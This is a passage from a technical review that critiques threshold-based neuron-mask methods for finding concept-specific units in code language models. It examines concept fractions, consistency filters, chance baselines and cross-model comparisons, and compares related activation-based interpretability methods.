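Units 1, 2, 3 and 5 are active in all three loops, so $A=\{1,2,3,5\}$. This set excludes units 6, 7 and 8 because each responds to something specific to one loop. The checker prompts share $B=\{1,2,4\}$. The concept-only set is therefore {3, 5}, the shared set is {1, 2} and the token-only set is {4}. The concept fraction is 2/4 = 0.5, and the Jaccard similarity of $A$ and $B$ is 2/5 = 0.4.

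The example requires a unit to be active in every prompt, which is a consistency filter of 100 per cent. A looser filter can change the result. If unit 5 were also active for "for" in a comment, it would still be concept-only at 100 per cent, because it is inactive for "for" in a string. With a filter of 50 per cent, it would enter $B$, and the concept fraction would fall to 0.25. A concept-only unit is therefore one that misses the cutoff for the checker prompts. At a cutoff of 80 per cent, it can still be active in up to 39 of 50 checker prompts.

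### Why zeros matter

In most transformers, an MLP block's output contains hardly any exact zeros, so a threshold divides a continuous range of values. Gao and colleagues add a function called AbsTopK at many points in the sparse model, including the output of each MLP block. It keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. They generally set $k$ to a quarter of the width, which would leave at most 512 of the 2,048 output coordinates active for any token.

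Take a block with eight outputs:

$$(0.9,\;-0.04,\;0.3,\;0.02,\;-0.6,\;0.1,\;0.05,\;-0.2).$$

With $k=2$, AbsTopK keeps 0.9 and −0.6. Thresholds of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5 then all give the mask {1, 5}. Without AbsTopK, they give masks of eight, four and two units, respectively. When Wilam later applied the method to two dense code models, the masks at 0.001 trivially included every unit.

The sparse model also gives more reason to interpret individual output coordinates. AbsTopK acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the output would change which values it keeps. The argument that one can rotate a residual stream without consequence therefore no longer holds. Each hidden neuron also writes to only a few coordinates, whereas in a dense model it shifts nearly all of them.

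These advantages mostly support a threshold close to zero. A threshold of 0.5 also removes values that AbsTopK kept, and the architecture gives no reason to choose 0.5 over 0.4. A zero also doesn't always mean that a unit was inactive before AbsTopK was applied, because AbsTopK can keep a value of 0.3 on one prompt and set it to zero on another where enough other coordinates have larger absolute values.

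Gao and colleagues tested whether on and off states are enough for a small circuit to do its task. They replaced the circuit's nodes with step functions that take only two values, chosen separately for each node. This often preserved performance on the task, but the results were noisy. One node in the circuit for counting brackets seems to need three levels, one each for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. According to OpenAI, Gao and colleagues used the same model as CSP-Atlas.

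### What the parameter sweep found

Wilam repeated the analysis with three thresholds and three consistency filters. The table gives the mean concept fraction as a percentage, first for grammatical constructs and then for builtins.

| Threshold | Filter at 20% | Filter at 50% | Filter at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 3.4 and 1.2 | 8.3 and 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 and 1.5 | 8.5 and 1.5 | 8.5 and 1.6 |
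| 0.5 | 9.9 and 0.5 | 9.9 and 0.5 | 9.8 and 0.3 |

Constructs scored higher than builtins at all nine settings, which is good evidence that the difference does not depend on one choice of threshold. The difference also makes sense, because `print` nearly always refers to the same function, while "for" has many uses outside a loop. But the nine settings amount to only about five different measurements, because the filter hardly matters at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5.

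At 0.001, a stricter filter raises the concept fraction for constructs from 1.6 to 8.3 per cent. This is probably because, as in the worked example, a stricter filter also shrinks the checker mask, which then subtracts fewer units.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. At a threshold of 0.5, the printed averages for constructs are roughly 20 to 30 times those for builtins. Wilam's main text gives the gap as an order of magnitude, and his appendix gives a range of 4 to 9 times for all nine settings. When the builtin average is only 0.3 or 0.5 per cent, a few units more or less would change the ratio considerably.

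The averages also do not show differences between layers and constructs. Six constructs consist of a single statement with no indented body: `import`, `from ... import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`. At a threshold of 0.001 and a filter of 80 per cent, their concept fraction was 0.1 per cent in layer 1 and 30.4 per cent in layer 5, with layers numbered from 0. For the 18 other constructs with keywords, it never exceeded 9.7 per cent.

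Wilam's most striking figure is a concept fraction of 62.5 per cent for the six single-statement constructs, in layer 5 at a threshold of 0.5. The masks contain only 16 units summed over all six constructs, and 10 of these are concept-only. One more shared unit per construct would lower the figure to 45 per cent.

He also clustered the constructs by the Jaccard similarity of their concept-only sets. In layer 3, the six single-statement constructs formed one of four clusters, although `break` and `import` do different things. Wilam concludes that the model organises constructs by computational structure and not by meaning. The evidence for this is limited, because the six no longer formed a single cluster in later layers, including layer 5, where their concept fraction peaks, though they remained closer to one another than to other concepts.

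Nineteen constructs, such as assignments and list comprehensions, have no keyword of their own. Wilam places them at the top of his ranking because the model cannot recognise them from a keyword. This reason is plausible, but without checker prompts there is no concept fraction to confirm it.

### Does a non-empty intersection show that a model encodes a concept?

All 106 concepts had a non-empty mask at all nine settings. Wilam takes this as evidence that the model has dedicated circuitry for each, since intersecting random masks of the same density would leave almost nothing.

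The claim about random masks is correct. If each of $N$ units is active on any prompt with probability $p$, independently of the other prompts, the expected number still in the intersection after $n$ prompts is

$$N p^{\,n}.$$

With 2,048 units and $p=0.25$, this gives an expected 512 units after one prompt, 32 after three, 2 after five, 0.5 after six and about $10^{-15}$ after 30.

Real units are not equally active, though. If unit $j$ has its own probability $p_j$, the expected number of survivors is

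$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j^{\,n}.$$

A unit that is always on has $p_j=1$ and contributes 1 to this sum regardless of the number of prompts. Suppose 10 of the 2,048 units are always on and the rest are active slightly less than a quarter of the time, so that the overall density is still 0.25. The expected number of units active on every prompt is then about 10.5 for six prompts and 10 for thirty, even if no unit is related to the concept. Finding more such units than the random masks give therefore shows only that some units are active much more often than others.

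Such units occur in networks of this kind. In the circuit that closes quotation marks in another of their sparse models, Gao and colleagues found an attention channel whose value appeared to be the same for every input. On general Python text, fixing the value at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. So the channel helps the model predict text, but its activity carries almost no information about the input. An MLP output coordinate could behave the same way if a constant term in the block keeps it on, or if it responds to something all the prompts share, such as being valid Python.

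The counts for layer 5 at a threshold of 0.5 look very much like this. The shared sets total 6 units for the six single-statement constructs, 23 for the 18 other constructs and 36 for the 34 builtins, or between 1.0 and 1.3 units per concept. The builtins have no concept-only units. One coordinate that is always on would produce most of this pattern and guarantee a non-empty mask for every concept. Wilam's summary does not identify the units, but his released masks would make this easy to check.

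Subtracting the checker mask solves part of the problem. If unit 9 is always on, the sets in the worked example become $A=\{1,2,3,5,9\}$ and $B=\{1,2,4,9\}$. Unit 9 is in both, so the concept-only set is still {3, 5}. This makes the concept-only set much better evidence than a non-empty $A$. But the concept fraction falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the Jaccard similarity rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Two models with the same number of concept-only units could therefore have different concept fractions because one has more units that are always on.

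The subtraction also removes only units that the checker prompts activate. A unit that responds to any indented block would be active in every `for` loop and inactive for "for" in a comment, so it would count as concept-only for `for`, and likewise for `while` and `if`. The concept-only set therefore contains units whose activity the keyword alone does not explain, but these units may not be specific to one construct. Finding units specific to `for` loops would also require subtracting the masks of other constructs.

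The same doubt is stronger for the dense models, where every unit above the threshold was active in all variations of a prompt, so the consistency filter removed nothing. Wilam interprets this as a sign that the units detect concepts reliably, but units that are always on would produce the same result.

A fairer test would intersect the sets of active units for prompts from many different concepts and count the units that remain. Units that are always active would remain in this mixed group too, so only the additional units that remain in a single-concept group would count as evidence for the concept. Wilam's later calibrated method makes this kind of comparison with shuffled labels.

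### Other definitions of an active neuron

Other researchers use active neurons to compare sentences or answers within one model, and they define "active" differently. *From Neurons to Semantics* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced NeuronXA, which measures how similarly a model represents a sentence and its translation. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced neuron agreement decoding, which generates many answers to a question and selects one by comparing the neurons active in each.

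| Method | Unit | Active when | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-Atlas | Output coordinate | Absolute value exceeds a fixed threshold | Consistency filter, then intersection over prompts |
| NeuronXA, binary version | Hidden neuron | Activation is above zero | Weighted average over tokens |
| Neuron agreement decoding | Hidden neuron | Contribution to the output token is among the largest | Union over tokens |

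#### Contribution to the output

Neuron agreement decoding ranks neurons by their effect on the model's next token. For a token $y$, Chen and colleagues define the contribution of hidden neuron $i$ as

$$c_i(y)=\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_y),$$

where $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the neuron's gate weights, $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the vector of its outgoing weights and $\mathbf{e}_y$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the score of token $y$. For each token, roughly the 500 neurons with the largest contributions count as active. If one neuron has a SiLU value of 4 and its outgoing weights have a dot product of 0.01 with $\mathbf{e}_y$, it contributes 0.04. A neuron with a SiLU value of 0.2 and a dot product of 1 contributes 0.2 and ranks higher, although a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the SiLU values would include only the first.

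Selecting a fixed number of neurons also removes the dependence on overall scale, since multiplying every contribution by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. The formula still depends on the scale of individual neurons because it omits the "up" factor of a SwiGLU block. Doubling a neuron's up weights and halving its outgoing weights therefore halves its contribution score. Using the full activation would avoid this.

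The active set for an answer is the union over its tokens, and the similarity between two answers is the Jaccard similarity of their sets. Chen and colleagues generated 64 answers per question and, in one version of the method, chose the answer whose set overlapped most with those of its nearest neighbours. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on competition mathematics, 74.6 per cent of answers were correct on average. Neuron agreement raised accuracy to 85.0 per cent, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7 per cent. With the non-reasoning version of the model, neuron agreement reached 55.0 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for voting.

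The method is more useful for code, where voting is impractical because correct programs can be written differently. Even there, the gains were small and inconsistent. For the reasoning model, accuracy rose from 96.0 to 98.2 per cent on one benchmark and fell from 61.9 to 61.7 per cent on another.

Chen and colleagues also found that correct answers to mathematics problems activated fewer distinct neurons than incorrect ones. Longer answers activate more neurons, but the difference remained at equal token counts. On code, the difference was weak and sometimes reversed, so a small active set is not a general sign of a correct answer.

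In *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule to select prompt examples. They grouped unlabelled questions by the Jaccard similarity of their active neurons and chose one from each group. In one set of results with Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 0.327 and random selection scored 0.325, each varying by about 0.007. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.418 and the best competing method 0.416, with much more variation. The overlap of active neurons may capture something about the questions, but these differences are too small to show that it selects examples better than existing methods.

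#### Above or below zero

NeuronXA uses a simpler rule, counting a hidden neuron as active if its activation is above zero. Huang and colleagues take this definition in part from work by Tang and co-authors on language-specific neurons, those associated with a particular language. Wilam cites Tang and co-authors as finding these neurons mainly in the top and bottom layers.

With a threshold of zero, unlike one of 0.5, multiplying a neuron's activations by any positive number doesn't change whether it counts as active. However, activations of 0.0001 and 100 still count equally. In a SwiGLU block, the sign of an activation can also be arbitrary, because reversing the signs of a neuron's up weights and outgoing weights flips the activation's sign without changing the network's function. Applying the threshold to the gate value instead of the full activation avoids this problem.

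NeuronXA gives each token $t$ in a sentence of $T$ tokens the weight

$$w_t=\frac{t}{1+2+\dots+T},$$

so later tokens, which have more context, count for more. If a neuron is on, off and on in a sentence of three tokens, its value for the sentence is 1/6 + 3/6 = 0.67. The sentence becomes a list of such values, one per neuron, and Huang and colleagues compare sentences by cosine similarity. The final score is the share of sentences that are more similar to their own translation than to any other, where the translation must also be more similar to them than to any other sentence.

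Huang and colleagues used active neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to match sentences with their English translations. On Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences, this method matched 57.8 per cent of sentences in widely used languages in both directions, while ordinary sentence vectors from the same model matched 16.9 per cent. The difference may arise because on-or-off values prevent a few very large activations from dominating the cosine. The advantage was much smaller on another dataset, FLORES-200, at 87.1 against 83.8 per cent. For less common languages in Tatoeba, ordinary vectors were slightly better for finding the English translation of a foreign sentence.

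Alignment was highest in the middle layers and lowest at both ends of the network, where language-specific neurons have been reported. With 100 sentence pairs, the scores correlated at 0.96 with performance on downstream tasks and at 0.85 with how well training in one language transferred to others.

Because the score is a share of sentence pairs, it does not refer to any particular neuron. Huang and colleagues could therefore calculate it for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and other models without matching their neurons. Concept fractions avoid the matching problem in the same way.

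## Comparing two code models through a fixed list of concepts

A researcher can compare two networks that have no shared list of neurons by scoring each network on the same concepts and comparing the two concept rankings. This doesn't require pairing any neurons.

Programming languages suit this approach because their grammars provide a finite list of constructs. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam used such lists to compare two code models.

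### The two-by-two design

Wilam compared two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (28 layers) and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (32 layers), on both Python and Rust. If Python and Rust differ in the same way in both models, the difference probably comes from the languages or their prompts. If Qwen and DeepSeek differ in the same way in both languages, the difference probably comes from the models or from how the method works on them.

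The inventories contain 58 Python and 57 Rust concepts, each with a keyword or name that can also appear outside its usual role. They leave out constructs without a keyword and Rust's ownership operators, such as `&`, whose symbol cannot be separated from its function. Wilam built masks from concept and checker prompts as in CSP-Atlas, with a threshold of 0.5, and calculated the concept fractions. The averages were:

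| Group (number in Python, Rust) | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructs with no nested body (6, 6) | 0.314 | 0.144 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
| Other constructs (18, 15) | 0.090 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| Python builtins, Rust "objects" (34, 36) | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| All concepts | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.215 | 0.201 |

The rankings of concepts in the two models had a Spearman correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. In Qwen, the concept fraction peaked around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust, while in DeepSeek it peaked at layers 6 to 7 for both. Wilam concludes that the same concepts get dedicated units in both models, but that the location of those units and the growth in their number from layer to layer differ. He calls the first result "task-determined", which by his definition means only that it was the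 same in both models, and the other two "model-determined".

### How much the rankings agree

Correlations this high would be very unlikely if the two rankings were unrelated. However, the Python figure could largely reflect the difference between grammatical constructs and builtins. Suppose both models had higher scores for all 24 constructs than for all 34 builtins, but the order within each group was random. The average ranks of the two groups would be 17.5 and 46.5, which are 29 apart, and the expected correlation would be the variance between the groups divided by the total variance of the ranks:

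$$\rho=\frac{\frac{34}{58}\times\frac{24}{58}\times 29^2}{(58^2-1)/12}=\frac{204}{280}=0.73 .$$

The observed correlation of 0.638 is below this. The real groups probably overlap, so some agreement within them is still possible, but the correlation does not show it.

The method contributes to the difference between the groups. In CSP-Atlas, Wilam explains that intersecting a builtin's masks across many constructs removes its role in each construct and leaves mostly the response to its name. Builtins therefore tend to have low concept fractions by design. In Qwen, the average for grammatical constructs with no nested body is 3.5 times the average for the other grammatical constructs, whereas in DeepSeek it is slightly below the average for the others.

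The Rust correlation is better evidence of agreement. The averages of the three Rust groups are within a factor of 1.5 of one another in both models, so differences between the groups are less likely to explain the correlation of 0.673. Calculating the correlation within each group would show whether such differences explain the result for either language.

The models may also agree more than the correlations suggest. Wilam attributes the remaining differences in rank to the models, but some could be measurement noise. If, in each model, new prompts produced a ranking that correlated at only 0.8 with the old one, two models with identical underlying rankings would also correlate at about 0.8. Without a repeat measurement, we don't know how far 0.638 is from the highest value the method could give.

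#### The same prompts in both models

A more serious problem is that both models received the same prompts. Suppose the `for` prompts are much longer than their checker prompts, while the `print` prompts are about as long as theirs. Any network that responds to length could then have a higher concept fraction for `for` than for `print`, even if it had not learned Python. Two such networks would produce the same ranking because of the prompts.

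Running the same prompts through copies of both models with random weights would test this. If the untrained copies gave a correlation of 0.5, much of the agreement would come from the prompts or from features the architectures share. Training would be the better explanation if the correlation were near zero. The activation threshold of 0.5 would need adjusting, since random networks may have activations so small that hardly any exceed it. It could be set so that the same share of units is active before and after training.

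*What, Where, and How* does not include such a baseline, but Wilam added one in his later work on OpenCoder-1.5B. He drew two separate sets of prompts and compared the patterns of neuron responses they produced. The cosine between the patterns was about 0.71 in untrained models, where the responses were much weaker, and at least 0.98 in trained ones. Prompts and architecture can therefore produce a fairly repeatable pattern without any learning. Because he used a different model and measure, we can't infer from this how much of the agreement between Qwen and DeepSeek comes from the prompts.

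### Different layers or different activation scales

The gap of 12 to 13 layers between the models is the study's most striking result, but a fixed threshold could produce it. Suppose a unit's activation is 25 per cent higher for a `for` loop than for the word "for" in a comment, at every layer of both models. Suppose also that the loop's activation is 0.08 times the layer number in one model and 0.03 times in the other.

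| Model and layer | Loop | "for" in a comment | Concept-only at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, layer 6 | 0.48 | 0.38 | No, neither passes |
| First model, layer 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | Yes |
| First model, layer 8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | No, both pass |
| Second model, layer 16 | 0.48 | 0.38 | No, neither passes |
| Second model, layer 18 | 0.54 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Second model, layer 21 | 0.63 | 0.50 (0.504) | No, both pass |

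The unit is concept-only at layer 7 in the first model and at layers 17 to 20 in the second. The measured peaks are more than ten layers apart, although the relative difference between the loop and the comment is the same everywhere.

Wilam's main argument for a real difference is that each model's peak falls in nearly the same place for both languages. Activation scale could also produce this pattern, because activations may grow with depth in much the same way for Python and Rust.

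The peaks also seem to depend on mask size. For the six Python constructs with no nested body, DeepSeek's masks are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12, yet the model's overall concept fraction peaks at layers 6 to 7. In a mask of two units, one concept-only unit gives a concept fraction of 0.5. The other 52 Python concepts may have larger masks at those layers, so the peaks should be reported with mask sizes. Qwen's masks are nearly full in late layers, so few units can be concept-only there.

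Selecting the same share of units in every layer, such as the 5 per cent with the largest absolute activations, would remove differences in overall scale. If the gap remained, the case for a real difference would be much stronger. Wilam's later results give another reason for caution. In OpenCoder-1.5B, leaving out the last layer changed which layer responded most strongly for 41 per cent of constructs, and he now compares all neurons together instead of layer by layer.

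#### How the masks grow

The evidence on how masks grow comes mainly from the same six Python constructs. Their masks expand sharply at layers 2 to 3 in Qwen, while in DeepSeek they stay nearly empty and then grow smoothly. A general difference in activation scale would affect every concept, so it would not easily explain an early expansion specific to these six.

For most concepts, though, the growth patterns look alike. Wilam classified each concept by how its mask size changes across the layers, and the two models' labels agreed for 88.6 per cent of Python concepts and 85.1 per cent of Rust concepts. He presents this as evidence that the models agree on *what* gets dedicated units, but the labels describe growth, so the agreement also weakens his claim that growth differs. No whole number of concepts out of 58 or 57 gives either percentage, so the classification must cover a different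 number of concepts. Some of the agreement could also be due to chance. If there were two labels, and the same label applied to 90 per cent of concepts in each model, the models would agree on 82 per cent of concepts by chance.

### Rust, Python and shared units

Average concept fractions are 2.9 times as high for Rust as for Python in Qwen, and 2.1 times as high in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes constructs more distinctive. The Rust fraction is 7.2 times the Python fraction for `return`, 5.1 times for `for` and 4.4 times for `if`.

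Much of the average difference comes from comparing Python's builtins with Rust's "objects", which appear to be mainly types and traits such as `Vec` and `Option`. Without these two groups, the averages in Wilam's table are still higher for Rust than for Python, by a factor of about 1.7 in Qwen and 1.5 in DeepSeek, but the gap is smaller than in the headline figures. For constructs with no nested body, Qwen's average is slightly lower for Rust than for Python. The two languages also need different prompts. If the checker prompts match the concept prompts better in one language than in the other, this could affect both models in the same direction.

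Wilam also measured whether one model uses the same units for equivalent concepts in the two languages, such as Python's `def` and Rust's `fn`. If $P$ and $R$ are the concept-only sets for Python and Rust at one layer, the sharing fraction is

$$\frac{|P\cap R|}{\min(|P|,|R|)},$$

averaged over the layers. There were seven pairs of concepts:

| Pair | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 0.340 | 0.525 |
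| Loop control | 0.289 | 0.330 |
| Branching | 0.271 | 0.517 |
| Return | 0.177 | 0.503 |
| Type definition | 0.146 | 0.434 |
| Module import | 0.129 | 0.250 |
| Function definition | 0.038 | 0.149 |
| Average | 0.199 | 0.387 |

The average is 1.94 times as high in DeepSeek. The order is similar in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.79, though this is based on only seven pairs.

Wilam counts a pair as shared if its score exceeds 0.10, but he does not compare this cutoff with the overlap expected by chance. If the larger of two sets contains a fifth of a layer's units, two unrelated sets share 0.20 on average. DeepSeek's higher scores could therefore come partly from larger sets. Chance overlap could be substantial in Qwen too. Wilam found that randomly chosen groups of Rust concepts in layer 14 had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.112. For two sets of equal size, that corresponds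 to a sharing fraction of $2\times 0.112/1.112=0.20$, almost exactly Qwen's average across the two languages. This estimate is rough because it uses only one layer and one language. A fairer control would be the score for mismatched pairs, such as Python's `for` and Rust's `use`.

Wilam did test concepts within Rust against chance. Nine type-related concepts in Qwen, including `Enum`, `Option` and `Iterator`, had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups. Wilam found the group by clustering the same data, so the reported probability of less than 0.001 is too low, but the difference is still large. He did not detect the group in DeepSeek. He made the main comparison at layer 14, shortly before Qwen's reported peak for Rust and well after DeepSeek's, so the group might appear at another layer in DeepSeek.

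### What two models can establish

Wilam groups the results into two processing styles. Qwen has late, sharp peaks, more distinct clusters and less sharing between languages, while DeepSeek has early peaks, smooth growth and more sharing. He argues that these differences reveal a common pattern because they could have varied independently. But any set of differences between two models will form two profiles. Testing whether the features belong together requires more models, and Wilam proposes adding a third next. He predicts, for example, that a model with an early peak will also have smoother growth and more sharing between languages.

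The design also cannot show why the models differ. Wilam acknowledges that the cause could be their training data, the course of training, their architecture or their random initial weights. Separating these causes would require changing one factor at a time, starting with two training runs that differ only in their seed.

The stage of training matters too. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed 169 Python constructs through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B and identified the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most strongly to each. In a later test of neurons' effects on predictions, only 14 per cent of those identified after 84 billion tokens were still in the set after 2 trillion, and the sets were still changing at the last checkpoint. The neurons that represent a concept can therefore differ even between checkpoints of a single training run. This result concerns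 individual neurons and does not show that the layer of peak response also changes during training.

Wilam names several other limits. The threshold misses weak activity spread over many units, both languages are imperative, and he tested the effect of removing units only in Qwen and only on Python. The models also have different numbers of layers, and their full sets of concepts differ, so he compares only the concepts they share.

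No one appears to have replicated the study independently. Wilam released the code and data as *Atlas2x2*, which includes masks at three thresholds and tables for each combination of language and model. Other researchers can use these to calculate correlations within groups or sharing scores for mismatched pairs. The release's 39 automated tests check the published numbers against the saved data but do not test the method on new prompts or models. Extracting the activations again would take little computing time, since the original needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and would also let researchers choose a threshold that selects the same share of units in both models.

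### Inventories of linguistic features

A fixed list can also consist of properties of the inputs. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024), Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues ask which linguistic features best explain the distances between sentences in each model. Their 2026 revision compares 43 language models from 10 families, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters.

Their 7,700 artificial sentences vary in 12 features, such as the number of the subject and the type of relative clause. For two sentences, let $\mathbf{d}$ be the list of their differences on these features, with 0 for the same category and 1 for a different one. Features such as word frequency use the numerical difference. The method then models the distance between the sentences' activation vectors as

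$$\hat D=\sqrt{\mathbf{d}^\top W\mathbf{d}},$$

where the learned matrix $W$ gives the weight of each feature and each pair of features. For two features with separate weights of 4 and 1, sentences that differ only in the first are 2 apart, those that differ only in the second are 1 apart, and those that differ in both are 2.24 apart. Training chooses $W$ so that the order of the modelled distances matches the order of the real ones as closely as possible.

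To find out how much a feature matters, Jalouzot and colleagues shuffle its values and measure how much this lowers the rank correlation between the two sets of distances on held-out sentences. The drops for all the features make up the layer's linguistic signature. Multiplying all activations by ten leaves the signature unchanged, so the method avoids the scale problem of a fixed threshold. But the signature describes a whole layer and doesn't identify neurons to remove.

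Comparing models of different depths requires aligning their layers. Jalouzot and colleagues use dynamic time warping, which preserves the order of the layers but can match one layer to several. If a feature's importance is 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 in a four-layer model and 0, 0.3 and 0 in a three-layer model, the method can match the middle layer of the second model to both middle layers of the first, giving a difference of zero. Dynamic time warping is therefore useful for comparing the order in which features become important, but it can hide a difference in depth like the one Wilam reports.

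Release date was the strongest predictor of how similar two models' signatures were, followed by model family. Parameter count, amount of training data and number of layers mattered less, and architecture type contributed little once the other factors were included. Comparing 43 models is a much better basis for studying what makes models similar than comparing a single pair. It still does not isolate a cause, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once, and Jalouzot and colleagues treat release date as a stand-in for these changes.

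The results give some indirect support for Wilam's claim that location depends on the model. The features predicted sentence distances best in the middle layers, with rank correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.2 near both ends. The relative depth of the best layer was similar within a model family but differed between families. The study did not involve code, though, and a general peak in the middle layers does not support a gap as wide as the one between Qwen and DeepSeek.

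### Inventories of languages and keywords

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, compared two 32-layer models, CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One of their concept lists consists of languages instead of constructs. They ran text in 11 programming languages and English through both models and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. They counted a neuron as active if its gate value, after the nonlinearity, was above zero.

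Let $p'_z$ be a neuron's activity rate in language $z$ divided by the sum of its rates in all languages. The method measures how evenly the activity is spread with the entropy

$$H=-\sum_z p'_z\log p'_z .$$

Entropy ranges from 0 for a neuron active in only one language to 2.48 for one equally active in all 12. The method selects neurons with low entropy whose activity rate reaches a threshold in at least one language. This threshold is the 95th percentile of the activity rates in each model, which is 0.531 for CodeLlama and 0.554 for Llama 3.1.

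In both models, most of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 4, followed by layers 18 to 22. Selected neurons can still respond to more than one language. Those selected for only one programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31, close to the output. This broad similarity between the models does not contradict Wilam's result, since the models are from the same family and a neuron specific to Rust need not respond to any particular Rust construct.

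The two models did differ in how much their languages share neurons. In Llama 3.1, switching off the neurons selected for one language usually harmed predictions in that language more than in others. The effect was less clear for C# and Java, which the model represents much like several other languages. In CodeLlama, only English had neurons with a clearly specific effect. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's later training, mostly on code, led its programming languages to share more neurons, but they would need other models to test this. Wilam also finds that the amount of sharing varies between models and cannot yet explain why.

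Their other inventory consists of keywords from 22 programming languages and a list of English words. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output matrix to an intermediate layer to see which tokens the model would predict there. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, intermediate layers produced words such as `range` and `until`, which are keywords in neither language. Across many translations, the probabilities of English words and programming keywords began to rise around layer 15 in both models. Comparing tokens avoids having to match neurons between models, but the length of each list affects the result. C++ and C# were among the most prominent languages in the intermediate layers, but they also have some of the longest keyword lists, so more tokens can be counted toward them.

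## What thresholding discards

Wilam's masks for Qwen and DeepSeek record only whether each output coordinate is active, so the method misses some units that clearly distinguish a `for` loop from the word "for" in a comment. The table gives four examples using a threshold of 0.5 and a consistency filter of 80 per cent.

| Loss | Activation in `for` loops | Activation for "for" in comments | Masks that include the unit |
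|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 6.0 | 0.6 | Both |
| Sign | 0.8 | −0.8 | Both |
| Weak activity | 0.4 | 0.1 | Neither |
| Variation between prompts | 0.9 in 35 of 50 prompts, otherwise 0 | 0 | Neither |

None of these units is in the concept-only set. But a classifier could separate loops from comments perfectly using any one of the units in the first three rows, and classify 85 per cent of the prompts correctly using the unit in the last row.

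### Magnitude, sign and variation between prompts

With a threshold of 0.5, activations of 0.51 and 50 count as the same, while 0.49 and 0.51 count as different. This may suit a unit with two activation levels, but it doesn't suit one that needs three, as one node in Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit seemed to.

Some researchers discard magnitude deliberately. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses SAE features to look for themes in survey answers and other texts. For each text, Carlson records only which of roughly 10,000 features were active on at least one token, on the grounds that the size of an SAE activation is still poorly understood. Carlson notes, however, that magnitudes remain useful for generating descriptions of the features. Zero is a natural threshold for SAE features because they are exactly zero on most inputs, whereas the output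 coordinates of a dense model are almost never exactly zero.

Discarding the sign is harder to justify because an MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so values of 0.8 and −0.8 change the stream in opposite directions. A mask based on absolute values includes the unit in both cases. Using separate masks for units above 0.5 and units below −0.5 would preserve the sign and still allow set operations.

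Intersecting masks increases the loss caused by variation between prompts. In CSP-Atlas, a unit had to pass the consistency filter for every builtin paired with a construct, or about 30 builtins on average. If a unit has an independent 85 per cent chance of being active on each prompt, it has an 88 per cent chance of passing a filter that requires activity in at least 80 per cent of a group of 50 prompts. Its chance of passing in all 30 groups is $0.88^{30}$, or about 2 per cent.

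Intersection also removes units that respond to only some uses of a concept, such as loops over lists. A table of how often each unit is active in each group of prompts would keep them.

### How much information a mask can contain

A unit with only two states can reveal a limited amount about the input. If it is active with probability $p$, the limit is its entropy,

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

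A unit's active-or-inactive state can carry at most 1 bit if the unit is active with probability $p=0.5$, about 0.29 bits at $p=0.05$, and zero if the unit is always active. Recording the sign as well can add at most $p$ bits, because the sign only matters when the unit is active. That is at most 0.05 bits at $p=0.05$, but up to 0.9 bits at $p=0.9$, nearly twice the 0.47 bits that the active-or-inactive state can carry there. Dropping the sign could therefore lose the most information in layers where nearly all units pass the threshold, such as Qwen's late layers.

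Even with these limits, a whole mask can hold a lot of information. If each of Qwen's 3,584 output coordinates in a layer is active 5 per cent of the time, the mask can contain up to about 1,000 bits, although correlations between units lower this. Identifying one of Wilam's 58 Python concepts takes fewer than 6 bits. In practice, identification depends on whether the units' states vary with the concept at all.

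A mask can never contain more information about a concept than the activations do. This is the data-processing inequality. If $C$ is the concept, $X$ the activations and $B$ a mask computed from them, then

$$I(C;B)\le I(C;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average. The inequality holds for any way of computing $B$ from $X$ alone.

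A mask can still help a classifier that is too simple to use all the information in the activations. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 or −2 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A linear probe applies a single cutoff, so it cannot separate the two cases. A mask with an absolute threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly, because taking the absolute value is a nonlinear step that the probe cannot perform. Better results from on-or-off values, such as those of Huang and colleagues on translations, therefore don't show that these values contain more information than the original activations.

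### Weak activity spread over many units

A fixed threshold performs worst when a concept changes many units slightly. Suppose a concept raises the average activation of each of 100 units from 0 to 0.1. Each unit's activation is independent and normally distributed around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

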